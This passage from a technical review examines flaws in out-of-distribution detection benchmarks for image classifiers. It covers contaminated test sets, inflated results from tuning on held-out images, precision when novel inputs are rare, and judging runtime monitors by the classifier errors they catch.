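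| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% |

In Places, 59.5% of the images show a known class. A detector that accepted these images at the same 95% rate as in ImageNet would accept about 57% of Places, but the best detector accepted only 25.3%. Even if every image it accepted showed a known class, it must have rejected more than half of the images that did. The known objects may be small or in the background, or the detector may be responding to some other difference between these photographs and ImageNet's. In either case, the benchmark counts the rejections as successes.

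Contamination also penalises better models. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a desert road with a pole, which is an ImageNet class, beside it. A vision transformer recognised the pole and was marked wrong for its confidence, while a weaker ResNet-50 was scored as correct because it did not detect the pole. When they removed such images from their Species sample, FPR95 fell by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance.

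Results on SSB-Hard remain poor after this correction. RMDS++ accepted 83.2% of the benchmark's images. Even if those included all of the 41.6% that show a known class, it accepted at least 71% of the truly new ones.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves and left out doubtful cases. They also made synthetic images like those a faulty camera might produce. Surprisingly many detectors had trouble with these, especially some that did well on photographs.

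### Controlling how similar the new classes are

A clean collection can still differ from ImageNet in style. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reduces this problem by drawing its images from ImageNet's parent collection, using classes hand-picked to avoid ambiguity. It contains 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Many modern detectors lost their advantage over older ones on this collection. *ImageNet-OOD* concludes that the modern detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift.

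The Semantic Shift Benchmark, the source of SSB-Hard, instead controls how similar the new classes are to the known ones. Vaze and colleagues chose 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard classes by their distance from the ImageNet classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. For birds, cars and aircraft, they used labelled attributes to make easy, medium and hard splits. But distance in WordNet doesn't guarantee that a class is new. The benchmark includes rainbow lorikeets, although ImageNet already has a class for lorikeets.

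*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* uses a seven-step scale of biological distance from the known species, and the best detector changes along it. The maximum logit did best on the closest species, while disagreement between networks did better on the most distant ones. An average over all distances would hide this difference. Biological distance is only a rough guide to appearance, since a hoverfly can look more like a wasp than like other flies. According to the paper, ImageNet's hierarchy is also a poor guide to how specific a class is.

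*Fi-ImageNet-1k* takes its conceptually new images from ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier project had reviewed all 50,000 validation images and assigned no valid class to 2,597 of them. Two annotators examined each of these using reverse image search and a language model's description, and a third joined for disputed cases. They kept 655 images with a definite label outside ImageNet's classes, covering 522 concepts.

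On EVA02-L, the best detector accepted 65.0% of the images from *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, compared with 16.9% for NINCO and 18.8% for ImageNet-OOD. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* suggests that NINCO and ImageNet-OOD may still differ from ImageNet in ways that a detector can exploit. But its images are also unusually hard, since each is in ImageNet only because somebody mistook it for a known class. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these explanations contributes to the gap.

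Another of its experiments tested SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. The model accepted 51.3% of the new images when its negative labels were lookalikes that a language model had proposed for each known class. It accepted only 6.0% when the negative labels were the correct names of the 522 concepts. The model's features therefore contain enough information to separate nearly all the new images from the known classes, but using that information required names that a designer would not have in advance.

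### Holding out a whole dataset

Even a perfect collection of test images gives misleading results if the designer has tuned the detector on images from it. Depending on the detector, tuning means choosing a constant or learning weights from OOD examples. Designers usually check for overfitting by testing on held-out images. Lee and Kang (2026) argue in *Dataset identity, not novelty* that this check is too weak because the held-out images still come from the same dataset.

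They divided the ID images and each OOD dataset into halves and compared two protocols:

- When they held out images, they fitted the detector on half of one OOD dataset and tested it on the other half.
- When they held out a dataset, they fitted the detector on the other OOD datasets and tested it on exactly the same images as before.

They call the difference in AUROC the "inflation". The experiments used 11 ImageNet classifiers with five OOD datasets, and six kinds of CIFAR-100 network with six OOD datasets.

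For comparison, Lee and Kang needed a score with nothing to tune. They used

S(x) = log min_c d_c − log Var_c(d_c)

where d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, computed as in Mahalanobis++. A known image is typically close to one class and much further from others, so the smallest distance is low and the distances vary a lot. A new image tends to have a larger smallest distance and less variation, which gives a higher score. The table gives the average AUROC:

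| Detector | ImageNet, images held out | ImageNet, dataset held out | CIFAR-100, images held out | CIFAR-100, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting | 0.8913 | 0.8913 | 0.8084 | 0.8084 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary scores | 0.9209 | 0.9015 | 0.8523 | 0.8042 |
| Linear fit on all features | 0.9891 | 0.9165 | 0.9451 | 0.7470 |
| Neural network on all features | 0.9908 | 0.9141 | 0.9421 | 0.7454 |

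On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features seems to improve on the unfitted score by 0.098, but only about a quarter of that gain remains on an unfamiliar dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 0.137 becomes a loss of 0.061. The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold, where the linear fit's FPR95 rises from 5.0% to 35.3% on ImageNet and from 26.2% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 72.7% for the unfitted score.

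### What the fit has learned

Lee and Kang use "dataset identity" for the part of the gain that disappears. Suppose most of the iNaturalist plants lie close to ImageNet's "plant pot" class in feature space. A linear fit can then learn that closeness to plant pots is a sign of novelty. That rule works on the other half of the iNaturalist images, but it doesn't help detect a strange machine, and it causes false alarms on real plant pots.

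They tested this explanation by giving the fit an image's distances to all the known classes in two versions. One kept the distances in a fixed order, so the fit could use the distance to a particular class, such as plant pots. The other sorted the same distances by size, which hid the class each belonged to. The inflation was 0.083 with the fixed order and 0.031 with sorted distances on ImageNet, and 0.168 and 0.068 on CIFAR-100. The fixed order gave the larger inflation on all 17 networks.

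The number of parameters mattered much less. With the same 13 summary scores as input, increasing the parameters from 13 to about 540,000 added only 0.016 to the inflation on ImageNet.

For a linear fit, geometry explains the effect. Let Δ_t be the displacement from the average features of ID images to those of OOD dataset t, and θ_t the angle between this and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. Lee and Kang convert AUROC to a scale without a ceiling, d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), and measure lengths and angles relative to the usual spread of the features. The predicted inflation in d′ is then

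‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t)

If all the OOD datasets lay in the same direction, the angle would be zero and a fit on some of them would work equally well on the rest. For the 13 summary scores, the average length is 1.61 and the average cosine is 0.891, so the length times one minus the cosine is about 0.18. For 13 random directions in feature space, the average length is 0.55 and the average cosine is 0.403, which gives about 0.33. The random directions separate the datasets less well, and a fit that uses them carries over much less to other datasets.

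Across 274 combinations of input and network, the predicted and measured inflation had a rank correlation of 0.973. A designer can calculate the prediction from the fitting data alone to see which fits to distrust. The formula assumes a linear score and the same spread of features for known and new images, so it applies only loosely to the neural network.

### The tuning step that survives

One common kind of tuning, choosing a single constant on a dataset that the benchmark sets aside for validation, showed essentially no inflation. With α chosen this way, the score min_c d_c − α Var_c(d_c) had a reported AUROC of 0.8940 on ImageNet and 0.8074 on CIFAR-100, and choosing α on other datasets changed either figure by no more than 0.0002. When Lee and Kang instead chose α on half of the dataset under test, the inflation was 0.005 on ImageNet and 0.015 on CIFAR-100.

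The safe step also made little difference compared with no fitting, gaining 0.003 on ImageNet and losing 0.001 on CIFAR-100. The validation dataset is one of the test datasets in each benchmark, so validation wasn't entirely separate from testing.

Fitting on more datasets reduces the inflation. With the distances in fixed order, inflation on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.259 with one other dataset to 0.168 with five. It was still falling at that point, but how far it would fall with fifty is unknown.

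A detector that passes this stricter test may still be relying on style. All five OOD collections for ImageNet differed from the ImageNet test images in more than content, so the direction they share could partly reflect how people collected them. Holding out a dataset keeps the detector from learning quirks specific to that dataset, but it can still learn quirks that all the outside collections share.

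### From scores to alarms

Benchmarks often contain about as many new images as known ones, but new cases may be rare in use. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is new, and a detector catches 40% of new inputs and falsely flags 5% of known ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would catch 40 of the 100 new ones and raise 4,995 false alarms on the 99,900 known ones, so only about 0.8% of its alarms would be real.

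If a share π of inputs is new, the detector catches a share r of them, and the false-alarm rate is f, then the precision, or share of alarms that are real, is

π r / (π r + (1 − π) f)

The same detector looks very different as π changes:

| Share of inputs that are new | True alarms per 100,000 inputs | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 | 2,500 | 89% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 4,500 | 47% |
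| 1% | 400 | 4,950 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 4,995 | 0.8% |

AUROC is the same in every row because it compares one new input with one known input, regardless of how common each is. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.84, which would be respectable on many near OOD benchmarks. Ahmed and Courville therefore preferred average precision, which averages precision over different thresholds. Average precision depends on the share of new images, so a benchmark has to use a realistic share or recalculate the result for one.

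Raising the threshold doesn't fix this detector. To still catch 40 new inputs and have half of its alarms be real, it would need a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. With the same bell curves, a threshold that strict would catch only two or three of the 100 new inputs, alongside about 40 false alarms.

When an input sets off no alarm, the chance that it is new falls only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,600, because 60 of the 94,965 accepted inputs are new.

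Whether the alarms are useful depends on how much trouble each one causes. If an expert needs a minute to check a photograph, checking 5,035 alarms takes 84 hours and finds 40 new specimens, or about two hours for each. A museum looking for undiscovered insects might accept that, but a car that braked for one camera image in twenty would be useless.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it stops

These calculations treat every alarm on a known input as a waste of time, but some of those alarms may stop a mistake. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor for a safety-critical system should be judged by the errors it stops, whatever the source of the input. They define the scope of a model f as the inputs it gets right,

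D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. A perfect monitor accepts everything within the scope and rejects everything else. They call this out-of-model-scope detection.

Nobody can say exactly where a distribution ends. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier has an accuracy of 93.7% on ordinary images and 80.4% on images with a moderate change in brightness. It isn't clear whether the altered images are out-of-distribution (OOD), even though we can check which ones the classifier gets wrong. If they do count as OOD, a perfect OOD detector rejects all of them, including the four in five that the classifier labels correctly.

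Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true source of every image. In at least half of their 18 tests with new classes, it still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because they occurred on familiar images. When they compared six real monitors, the ranking by OOD detection differed from the ranking by errors caught. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* accepts the argument and describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

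The proxy gets much worse when new inputs are rare. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are new, a classifier with 90% accuracy on known inputs makes 9,990 errors on those and 100 on the new ones, so a perfect detector of new classes would stop only 1% of the classifier's errors. However, if 2,000 of the 4,995 false alarms in the earlier example fell on inputs that the classifier had mislabelled, the share of useful alarms would rise from 0.8% to about 41%.

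The same criterion can change how designers build a monitor. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which adopts it, points out that training data usually contain inputs the classifier gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues removed these images before fitting one simple monitor, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

### Correct answers without the concept

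One objection to this criterion is that a model can give a correct output without understanding the input. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass under them labels every cow in a meadow correctly, so a monitor that checks only for errors won't detect the problem. Similarly, a self-driving car that mistakes an elephant for a lorry may brake correctly without having any concept of an elephant.

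How much a missing concept matters depends on what else the system has to do. A car that only has to stop for large objects doesn't need to tell elephants from lorries. If it also has to predict where the object will go next, the missing concept will probably cause an error a few seconds later. A classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows will likewise make mistakes on photos of cows on a beach.

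Understanding is hard to measure directly, but an experimenter can change the background, or ask the system for a prediction that depends on the concept, and count the errors. This applies the criterion of Guérin and colleagues to a wider set of inputs and outputs. It also avoids raising an alarm over distinctions that the task will never require.

For a classifier with a fixed list of labels, the two views agree about new classes. Guérin and colleagues note that the classifier cannot be right about an input whose class is not on its list, so every such input produces an error. These errors are easy to miss in the total. In the example with 10,090 errors, a monitor that stopped 90% of the ordinary ones and none of the 100 on new inputs would still stop 89% overall. An operator who wants fewer mistakes should probably install it, but testing whether it can detect a missing concept requires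 counting the errors on new classes separately.

### What a fair test would need

To test whether a detector can recognize a new concept in an input that looks ordinary, a researcher could pair each photograph of a new concept with one of a known concept from the same source that has nearly the same MSP, energy score, feature distance and likelihood. Detectors based on those scores would then have an AUROC close to 0.5 by design, so the test couldn't rank them, but it would show what another detector adds. The researcher would have to choose which scores to match beforehand, because matching on everything a new detector measures would make that detector fail too.

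Someone also has to verify that the concept is new. This means checking that the photograph shows no known class, as was done for NINCO and *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, and that the concept is absent from the model's training data, including any used for pre-training. The second check is easy for a model trained from random weights, but for a large pre-trained model it may require testing with things that did not exist when its training data were collected.

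A probe could then show which new concepts the features separate from their matched partners. The researcher should report results for those concepts separately, because a better detection score computed from the same features could help only with them.

Designers have to tune a detector's constants on concepts and sources that the test doesn't use. For example, they might tune it on unknown birds from one museum and test it on unknown insects from another. They could still fairly set the alarm threshold on known insects from the second museum, since an operator would have those. The test should also include known insects photographed in dim light or with a different camera. If the detector flags these as often as the new species, it is probably responding to how the images look rather than to whether the species is new.

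A benchmark's precision also depends on its number of images. The 655 images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* are enough to estimate, to within about 4 percentage points, the share of new images a detector accepts. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.04% takes far more known images, because even 50,000 would produce only about 20 false alarms.

Existing tests meet some of these requirements. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* has verified labels and a single source, but it doesn't match images by their scores, and many of the models tested on it had much broader pre-training. It also has little more than one image per concept, so it can't test methods that need several examples of the same new concept. The species splits control what the network was trained on, but they don't match images by score either. The Adjacent OOD benchmark repeats its random splits within one collection, and MVTec LOCO keeps the products and camera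 the same while the arrangement changes.
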